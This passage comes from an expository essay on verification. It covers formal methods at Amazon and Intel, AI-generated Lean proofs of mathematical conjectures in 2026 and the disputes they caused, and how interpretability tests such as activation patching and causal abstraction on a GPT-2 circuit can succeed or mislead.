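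Engineers still found the models useful because a correct program needs a sound design, and code that faithfully follows a wrong design will look right to a reviewer. The models were also short, ranging from about 100 to 940 lines in the cases Newcombe and colleagues list. When engineers wanted to change a running service, they could change the model first and check it again. Constant change was one of the main reasons for having a model at Amazon, although De Millo and colleagues had doubted that verifications would survive it. Having a model also gave engineers the confidence to try risky improvements in speed.

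By 2025 AWS was using a wider mixture of methods. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers had struggled with TLA+. The 2015 article had reported that engineers at all levels got useful results within two or three weeks, but the first users were probably unusually keen. AWS now also uses P, a modelling language closer to ordinary programming. Since 2023 a tool called PObserve has compared records from running systems with their P models. This can show where the code departs from the design, but only for behaviour that has occurred.

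Much of the rest is testing, often against a formal specification that defines the right answers. Engineers also feed random queries to a database split across many machines and compare the results with those of an unsplit version, much as researchers used Csmith to compare compilers. AWS reserves proofs of code for a few critical parts, such as Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Cedar's developers proved security properties of one version, then tested whether the faster version that customers use gives the same answers. AWS also used HOL Light to prove the correctness of changes that made some encryption code up to 94% faster.

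### What moved each company

The cost of the Pentium fault clearly influenced Intel. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) write that Intel has focused on formally verifying arithmetic circuits ever since 1994, and Harrison's slides include the line "We don't want another FDIV!" (FDIV is the division instruction). McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, reports second-hand that managers ordered that nothing like it should happen again, and that proofs of the Pentium's arithmetic began in 1996. But a company did not need an expensive failure of its own to adopt formal proof. Intel's rival AMD also proved its arithmetic correct, although its managers had presumably noticed what the fault cost Intel. Newcombe and colleagues do not mention any single disaster that led Amazon to TLA+.

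The agreed standard helps to explain why chip companies concentrated on arithmetic. Harrison's *Floating-point verification* contrasts arithmetic with targets for which a widely accepted specification is harder to find. Russinoff, in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance*, derived the statements he proved about AMD's K7 processor from the same standard. His earlier paper on the square-root instruction of AMD's K5 led the company to change the chip's internal program. Amazon had no such standard for its own designs, but its engineers could write the requirement themselves, since hardly anyone would dispute that a storage service should keep the data it has confirmed.

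Automation mattered more to how far the methods spread. Intel's main technique is symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on symbols that each stand for many possible values. It is related to the method RSRE used on VIPER, but more powerful. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes formal verification of the units that carry out instructions as standard in nearly all Intel Core projects over the previous two decades. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, reports that for the Core i7, Intel made formal verification the main check on that part of the chip and dropped coverage-driven testing there entirely. A skilled person still had to guide the proof for square roots. At Amazon, the model checker automated the search, but TLA+ was hard to write, so the company turned to P.

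The best-documented reason Amazon adopted formal methods is that they found faults testing had missed. Newcombe had tried to persuade colleagues to use them before DynamoDB, but they had almost no time to spare. The 35-step bug gave him and his colleagues an example to present, and a team working on the storage service S3 asked for help immediately after seeing the presentation. Newcombe and his colleagues called it "Debugging Designs" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", because engineers associated them with impractical research.

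Nearly all this evidence comes from employees, many of whom had introduced the methods themselves and wrote about the projects that went well. In *Scaling Correctness*, a podcast from Antithesis, Marc Brooker of AWS says that early investment in correctness speeds up delivery, but neither company has published a comparison of similar teams with and without formal methods. The companies' decisions are more persuasive. Amazon's managers set aside engineers' time for TLA+ in their annual plans, and Intel gave up a form of testing on a part of the chip where another mistake could have led to another recall.

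## Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Formal proofs used to take so much skilled labour that they were rarely justified outside chip arithmetic and software like seL4. In 2026 AI models began to find new theorems and write the formal proofs too, often within days. Mathematicians were left to decide what the checked statements meant and which ones were worth having.

### A counterexample that people rewrote

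In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He got slightly more than n pairs by arranging the points in a grid and choosing a distance to suit the grid's size. For example, in a grid with spacing 1, a point in the middle has only 4 others at distance 1, but it has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 points one unit away. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

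On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. By replacing the grid's coordinates with numbers from more elaborate number systems, the model found arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, for a fixed ε above zero. There was no formal proof yet. Instead, nine mathematicians posted a shorter version for human readers the same day, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which also simplified the argument. Will Sawin, for example, saw that a single prime number could replace the many that the model had used. In this version ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero is enough to disprove the conjecture.

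They were so quick because OpenAI had approached them before the announcement. Daniel Litt recalls that OpenAI asked him to check the proof because he knew some of the number theory. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail, but that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. So even among the nine, some of the belief in the proof depended on trusting colleagues.

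Formal proofs soon followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line proof, written by an automated system, that assumed two older theorems. The researchers manually compared the statements of those theorems with the published sources.

### Ten results with certificates

On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results, each with a Lean proof written by the model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, which excludes attempts at problems the company failed to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company had tried other major problems without success.

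Kallel and El Louadi compared the two releases later that month, using their division of the checking among a machine, an expert and a community. The cost of having a machine check a proof is falling towards zero, but comparing a statement with its meaning still takes an expert about as long as it ever did. Suppose a lab has a budget B and each checked result costs g. Specialists have H hours to spare, and each statement takes a hours to assess. Then

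results produced = B/g, and results assessed = H/a.

As g falls, the first number grows without limit while the second stays where it was.

They also measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements at 55.6 KB, so a reader who trusts the checker can skip more than 99.7% of the material. But the statements contained 218 local definitions written for these results instead of taken from Lean's shared library, which many people have examined. One result, about lattice problems used in cryptography, included its own definition of a Turing machine. Someone has to compare each definition with the usual meaning of the term. OpenAI described the whole release in its records as "agent-reviewed", so as far as those records show, a model did this work.

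### Two quantifiers in the wrong order

In mathematics, the specification gap can come down to the order of two quantifiers, phrases such as "for every" and "there is". Kallel and El Louadi take an example from Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Inside a ball of finite radius r, a packing may do slightly better, so the statement allows for an error:

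density within radius r ≤ π/√18 + c/r.

The intended claim was that one number c works for every packing and every r. Flyspeck's version was that for every packing there is a number c that works for every r, so c can change from one packing to the next.

Suppose we want to bound the density of a packing within radius 1,000. If c = 10 works for all packings, the density is at most about 75%. If c depends on the packing, it may be 1,000 for some packing, and the bound becomes 174%, which is useless. A proof assistant will still accept a proof of this weaker claim, because the claim is true.

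In this case the weaker claim still implies Kepler's conjecture, because for any single packing c/r shrinks to zero as r grows, however large c is. The only loss is a uniform bound for finite balls.

Two different theorems could both go by the name "the unit-distance conjecture is false". One has a formal proof listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. It establishes that for every constant C, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances. This contradicts one form of Erdős's conjecture, but because C/log log n shrinks to zero, it does not rule out a maximum of n^(1+o(1)). The other theorem, OpenAI's result, does rule that out. The difference is explained in the package's description, but a reader who saw only the name would miss it.

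### The Connes dispute

One of the August results disproved a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980. The conjecture concerns groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, like the rotations of a cube. From any group, mathematicians can build a von Neumann algebra, a system of infinite matrices. Different groups sometimes produce the same algebra, but Connes conjectured that this cannot happen when a group satisfies two conditions.

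A group satisfies the infinite-conjugacy-class (ICC) condition if, for every element x except the identity, the products gxg⁻¹ take infinitely many values as g runs through the group. Roughly, a group has Property (T) if, whenever it acts by rotations on a space, possibly infinite-dimensional, and barely moves some vector, it leaves some nonzero vector exactly where it is.

A small example illustrates the idea behind the counterexample. The binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a group whether they are added with or without carrying. With carrying, 01 + 01 = 10, and 01 has to be added four times to get back to 00. Without carrying, 01 + 01 = 00. The two groups are different, but their algebras are the same because each contains only the information that there are four points. In *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) explains that OpenAI's model combined infinite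 versions of such groups with another group that moves the points around. The resulting algebra preserves the points and their movements but not the rule for adding.

Within a day, J. L. Nielsen posted a paper claiming that one of OpenAI's groups satisfied neither condition. According to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Nielsen traced the 37,000 lines of Lean and argued that the steps establishing ICC concerned a transformed object instead of the group itself. On this account, the group had central elements. A central element x commutes with every element g, so gxg⁻¹ is always x and ICC fails. An OpenAI mathematician disputed the critique, other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory, and some doubted who or what had written it.

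Nielsen offered three possible explanations for how the code could pass. The Lean definition of property (T) might not match the usual one. The proof might cover only part of the group. Or the group in the code might not be the group in OpenAI's written account.

The Lean proof refutes Connes's conjecture unless one of its definitions is wrong. The proof cannot cover just part of the group, because Lean would reject a step that applied a fact about one object to another without a proof that it carries over. If the code and the written account describe different groups, the account needs correcting, but the groups in the code are still counterexamples. Nielsen's objections came with Lean code that also compiled. Lean cannot accept both that a group is ICC and that the same group is not, so Nielsen's theorem presumably concerns some other group, which puts the specification gap in the critique.

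Kallel and El Louadi seem to be mistaken about where the disagreement lies. They confirm that OpenAI's statement explicitly includes ICC and defines it in the standard way. Yet they conclude that reading the statement is not enough, because they think the dispute is over whether the steps behind it apply to the groups, which the checker had already settled.

They raise a better question about OpenAI's definition of property (T), which considers only spaces in the same "universe" as the group. Lean sorts its objects into universes by size. The restriction is harmless here because OpenAI's groups are countable. If a countable group barely moves a vector in a very large space, that vector and its images span a much smaller space that the definition does cover. Any fixed vector in the smaller space is also fixed in the larger one. A specialist would still have to read the other definitions, and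 in late August Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that one had.

The conjecture is false whatever such a reader might find. Zhou, working with an earlier OpenAI model, had assembled a different counterexample by 27 July, and describes OpenAI's groups as satisfying both conditions. Mowshowitz reports that Levent Alpöge had Anthropic's Claude Fable solve the same problem within a day of the August release. Independent disproofs are a good reason to reach a verdict, though Kallel and El Louadi list the extra counterexamples among the signs of a community unable to reach one. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, records the conjecture as disproved.

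The public argument continued after the mathematical doubt had been resolved. In mid-September, theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing Nielsen's abstract, which claimed that the conjecture "remains open". A similar argument followed Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) describes many people spreading a supposed refutation of that proof, although the Lean code was public.

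### What specialists did with the other results

Kallel and El Louadi contrast a quick verdict in May with a failed one in August, but another August result was received much better. The model had constructed a group that is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a particular way. MathWorld's *Soficity Conjecture* lists two follow-up papers from 2026, one strengthening part of the argument and one constructing a non-sofic group with further properties. De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would ever build on a machine's proof in this way. It may have helped that the formal statement needed only 3 local definitions, compared with 22 for Connes. The argument was also short enough for specialists to take over.

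Those specialists then disputed how new it was. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing result used an argument from his own 2016 paper without credit. OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. Proof checkers do not detect whether a correct proof takes its main idea from someone else.

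A machine check also doesn't explain why a proof works. Henry Yuen had spent years on another of the ten problems, one about quantum games. He presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version, but added, "I don't understand it yet". By November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, was reporting a race among mathematicians to simplify AI proofs.

### Old theorems and hundreds of new ones

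On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported that the model had attempted about 4,000, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Kallel and El Louadi had asked for this kind of figure in August. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which human authors also make and a proof checker would catch. But the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, found that only about 45% of the papers came with checkable code, which left some 400 for people to check by reading. For the other 325 or so, if a specialist needed three days to assess each formal statement, the work would take nearly a thousand working days.

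A machine check may also cover only part of what a manuscript claims. On 4 December OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the public Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the manuscripts claim infinitely many.

AI agents also formalised theorems that people had already proved. In September Anthropic published a complete checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. After Andrew Wiles announced his proof in 1993, the referees' questions exposed a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor closed in 1994. The formal proof confirms the theorem, but it may not confirm every step of the published proof, because a formal proof can take a different route.

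In October the company Axiom Math finished a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and few people can have read it all. Axiom Math reported that its agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. This supports both sides of the 1979 dispute, because mathematicians reached the right theorem by reading and reworking one another's papers but also left mistakes in print for decades.

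The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier for a reader to check than that of the classification of finite simple groups. Anyone who knows what a power is can compare the formal version of Fermat's theorem with the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A formal statement of the classification has to define 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. Leaving out a real simple group would make the theorem false, so no proof could pass. But a proof could still pass if a careless definition let in too much, and only a reader would notice that error.

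### Whether a machine could judge the meaning

Kallel and El Louadi argue that matching a statement to its meaning can never be mechanised, because the regress they take from Fetzer ends only when a person makes a judgement. They are right about proof checkers, but their argument shows only that the last step is a judgement, not that a person must make it. A language model that compares Connes's paper with a Lean file is attempting the same task as a specialist, and how well it does this has to be tested by experiment.

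One objection is that benchmarks for such work depend on people having matched the statements beforehand. That is true, but a specialist also learns what Connes meant from other people's papers and examples. A more practical worry is that bad statements are common. The QbitAI article cites an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five widely used Lean benchmarks, including theorems that were vacuously true. The audit shows that there are many problems for reviewers to catch, but not whether models would catch them.

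Proof checkers can at least reduce how much people have to read to check definitions. An AI model can prove that a local definition is equivalent to one in the shared library, so people who have already examined the library's definition don't have to examine the new one from scratch. It can also prove that a definition gives the correct result on familiar examples. For example, the integers under addition do not have property (T), so a definition of the property that they satisfy must be wrong.

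Researchers could test whether models can make the remaining judgement by planting misplaced quantifiers and faulty definitions in correct statements, then comparing how many of these errors models and specialists find. If models did as well as specialists, H would no longer limit how many results get assessed.

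## Intervention tests for explanations of neural networks

Once Lean had accepted the disproof of Connes's conjecture, people only had to check the definitions. Interpretability researchers have no comparable checker for an explanation of a neural network. They test an explanation by changing the network's internal values and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Since 2022 they have tried many of these tests on a single circuit in GPT-2 small.

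### The circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John reached the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and words with higher scores are more probable. The right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name roughly 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

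GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the proposed circuit contains 26 of them. Duplicate-token heads detect that John has appeared before and record where. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. Four other classes of head play supporting roles, including one that lowers the score of the correct name, possibly to limit the penalty for mistakes.

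Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's signal with the signal it gives on a sentence with three random names, and checked whether the logit difference fell. They also tested the role they had assigned to the name mover heads. When they passed a name through one of these heads, the same name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

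### One patching calculation

An activation patching experiment takes three runs of the model. Suppose the clean run uses the sentence about Mary and John, and Mary's score exceeds John's by 3. The corrupted run uses the same sentence except that Mary gives the drink, so John becomes the right answer and the difference falls to −1. In the third run, researchers use the corrupted sentence again but give one component the value it had in the clean run. If the difference is now 2, the share of the gap that the patch restored is

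(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%.

This does not mean that the component accounts for 75% of the behavior, because another component might carry the same information and also restore 75% when patched alone. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, part of an online guide to such tests, adds that the score depends on the prompts and on how researchers disable components. The score also does not show that the chosen components are sufficient, or that no other set would score as well.

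### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests a proposed circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences with three unrelated names. They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.56 for the full model and was 0.46 lower for the circuit alone, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

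A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical parts, either of which can produce the right name alone. A circuit with only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. If a researcher instead removes one part at a time, they will see no change and may conclude that neither matters. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

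They designed the completeness test to catch such omissions. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example with two identical parts, let C contain only the first part, and let K be that part too. Removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, but the model still has the second part and succeeds. The large gap reveals that the circuit was incomplete.

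A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

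The minimality test checks for unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set K of other heads such that removing the head after removing K changes the circuit's performance. Every head passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later applied statistical tests to several published circuits and found two that could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

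The three tests can rank circuits differently. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, at least as good as the full circuit's, but removing random sets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. A lab that reported only faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer the full circuit.

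The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the errors. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

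The circuit failed the hardest completeness test, but in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* the prominent interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called it perhaps the third example of a well-understood circuit in a real model. He was presumably judging the evidence as a whole, which seems reasonable for a research result. An auditor, however, would have to say how large a gap is too large, and Wang and colleagues did not set a limit.

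### Causal scrubbing

The three tests mainly show which heads matter. *Causal Scrubbing*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where most of Wang's team worked, describes a more general test that also covers what each part computes. Redwood's researchers complained that evaluating an interpretation required a deep understanding of each case and a good deal of personal judgement. They wanted a procedure that derives the test mechanically from the explanation.

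The researcher draws a diagram of the network's components and a simpler diagram of the proposed explanation, then matches the two. Suppose a network receives three numbers and must report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the answers, and C is irrelevant.

The first number is greater than 3 in both of the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the explanation is right, the researcher can run the network on the first input but give A the value it has on the second, and the network should perform just as well. The same swap is not allowed for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C can take its value from any input.

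Causal scrubbing starts at the output and works back towards the inputs, making every swap the explanation allows with randomly chosen replacements. If the network performs much worse afterwards, the explanation must have treated something important as irrelevant. The replacements come from real inputs because a zero or an average may be a value the component never normally produces. The network might then fail because the value is strange, even if the component carries no relevant information.

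A vague explanation can easily pass the test. "The network turns its input into its output" allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore have to consider how specific an explanation is as well as how well it scores. The test also cannot distinguish between explanations that group the inputs in the same way. For example, the claim that A checks whether the first number is at most 3 allows the same swaps as the claim that A checks whether it is greater than 3. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method cannot rule out every incorrect explanation. Its researchers expected to accept arguments that later arguments might overturn, which does not happen with a valid proof.

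### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) proposes a common theory for patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and several other methods. The theory is meant to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks. It treats an explanation as an algorithm with named variables. The explanation is correct if changes to the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the network.

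One standard task has four items and the question

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm uses a variable P to record whether the first pair matches and a variable Q to record whether the second does, then answers yes if P and Q are equal. For the items A, A, B, B, both variables are true and the answer is yes. For the items A, B, C, C, the variable P is false. If a researcher runs the algorithm on the first input but replaces P with its value from the second, P and Q differ and the answer becomes no.

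The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. The part that supposedly holds P gets its value from the second input, while everything else runs on the first. If the network's answer also changes to no, the explanation has passed one trial. The share of trials in which network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. For a perfect abstraction, they agree for every allowed change i:

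τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes to one into changes to the other.

The researcher has to supply these translations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement alone does not show where the network stores each variable. To show that, the researcher also needs an alignment, which assigns a separate group of units to each variable.

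Because networks often spread one variable over many units, researchers may first express a layer's activations in new coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search learns the coordinates by adjusting them until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. This avoids much of the guesswork, but the search optimises nearly the same quantity that researchers later report as evidence.

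### Waking a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can find a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three internal units, with values

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit does all the work. The first has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

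Suppose x is 1 and a researcher patches in information from a run where x was 5. Patching h₃ correctly changes the output to 5. But the researcher might instead patch along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. This replaces the sum of the two units, which is 1, with the sum from the other run, which is 5, and leaves their difference at 1. The patch therefore sets h₁ to 3 and h₂ to 2, while h₃ stays at 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃, because variation in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, has activated the dormant unit h₂.

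Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, in one layer outside the attention heads, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task. Patching the direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. It would be odd for one direction to carry information that the layer containing it does not.

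They then split the direction into a part that can reach the output and a part that cannot. Patching only the first part removed 13.5% of the logit difference, and patching only the second removed none. For comparison, they found another direction in the residual stream, the main channel between layers. Patching it removed 140.7% of the difference, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. Patching only the part of this direction that could reach the output still removed 127.5%, so it passed the check that the other direction had failed.

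According to Méloux, Portet and colleagues, Wu and others replied that an explanation found by alignment search is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model. This is a fair defence if control is the aim, but it does not help an auditor who wants to know how the model works when nobody is patching it.

By then, the GPT-2 circuit had become a shared reference. Makelov and colleagues had reason to suspect the layer because another team had already studied the same task in detail. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described how mathematicians come to trust theorems through this kind of reuse. In this case, reuse exposed a fault that was not apparent from the high patching score.

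### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

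The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a system of logical operations in about 536 ways on average, which gave more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be stored. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

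Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

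These counts are high partly because the test was lenient, requiring only that a circuit give the right answers when run alone. Wang's completeness test would probably reject some of the 85, but a single circuit would still have many readings, and the competing placements would remain. Méloux and colleagues doubted that choosing the simplest explanation would work, since simplicity did not identify a single explanation in their experiments.

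They acknowledged that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but thought anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also questioned whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer may accept either of two circuits if both predict the model's behaviour. But if two auditors name different circuits as the cause of a dangerous behaviour, a lab will not know which to repair.

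*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit more modestly, as a small set of components that recovers much of the model's performance under a stated intervention and evaluation procedure. Several circuits can meet this definition without contradicting one another, but finding one does not show that it is the model's only mechanism.

### A random network that passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction places almost no limit on explanations if researchers may use any translation they like. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

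- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

If a layer's state identifies the input, a complicated enough translation can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and then move the network into a state that produces the desired output. The algorithm's variables are in the translation, and the network need not use them.

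Sutter and colleagues then showed that computers can learn such translations. They used the naming task with Pythia language models that had 31 million to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on new sentences even for untrained models, which had random parameters and could not do the task. In the task with two pairs of items, a small random network reached more than 80%.

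Like the sorting specification that an empty list could satisfy, the test accepted almost anything. Trying the method on a random network, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues recommend, would have revealed the problem.

The theorem shows only that a translation exists, and finding one may require detailed knowledge of the network and every input. Some searches failed in practice. One algorithm for the second task, which copied the first item before calculating the answer, scored about 50% with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the translation being too small, which suggests that the score partly measured how powerful the translation was.

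Researchers can make the test stricter by allowing only linear translations, which roughly means rotating the coordinates. For the naming task, linear translations came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained. But this restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't. Researchers risk accepting nonsense if they relax the restriction and may miss real mechanisms if they keep it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. Researchers had earlier debated how complex a probe (a small model trained to read information from a network) should be, but they never agreed on an answer.

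### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should at least state their assumptions. A patching score measures what changed after an intervention. To conclude that a particular circuit causes the behaviour, a researcher must also assume, for instance, that the patch did not activate a dormant path. Lin and Liu summarise this as "Validation is not identification", where identification means showing that the evidence supports one causal conclusion over its rivals.

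Lin and Liu audited 30 interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. But the two people who coded these papers read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to show whether such a section existed. A smaller audit of ten papers searched the main text and also found no dedicated section, though six of the ten discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and do not present the results as estimates for the whole field.

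The coders also often disagreed, giving the same rating for disclosure of assumptions in 57% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions.

Lin and Liu are somewhat unfair in saying that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads and never considered parallel paths. The circuit has 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues used their completeness test to look for parallel paths missing from the circuit. But they did not check whether patching itself could activate a path that the model normally leaves unused.

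The proposed rule has five parts. Authors should:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list their assumptions in a numbered section;
4. test each main assumption, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what happens to the conclusions if the assumptions fail.

For the GPT-2 circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant path, that patching does not open new paths, and that the logit difference measures the behaviour well.

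Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that some researchers see interpretability as engineering rather than causal science. The rule would not apply to them if they avoided causal language. The second is that it may be too early for formal requirements. Lin and Liu reply that they are only asking authors to write down the assumptions their experiments already rely on, not to adopt a particular theory of causation. The third is that authors will paste in standard paragraphs to satisfy reviewers. Lin and Liu want reviewers to reject empty statements, but the low agreement between their own coders suggests that reviewers would often disagree about which statements are empty.

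The rule resembles Avra Cohn's request that anyone who called a chip verified say what the proof assumed. The rule would give critics something definite to attack, but it would not show that an explanation is right. Lin and Liu observe that economists adopted a similar convention for causal claims and still argue about them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a related demand, that researchers state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence.

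### Repairs and common tools in 2026

In 2026, several groups tried to make the tests more uniform. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a software toolkit that combines methods for finding circuits with six diagnostics for evaluating them. By its count, an earlier toolkit, Auto-Circuit, supported about two of the six. Shared software makes it easier for two teams to run the same test, though they still have to choose the prompts and decide what score is good enough. Barez and colleagues propose a general evaluation framework with five dimensions and a combined protocol.

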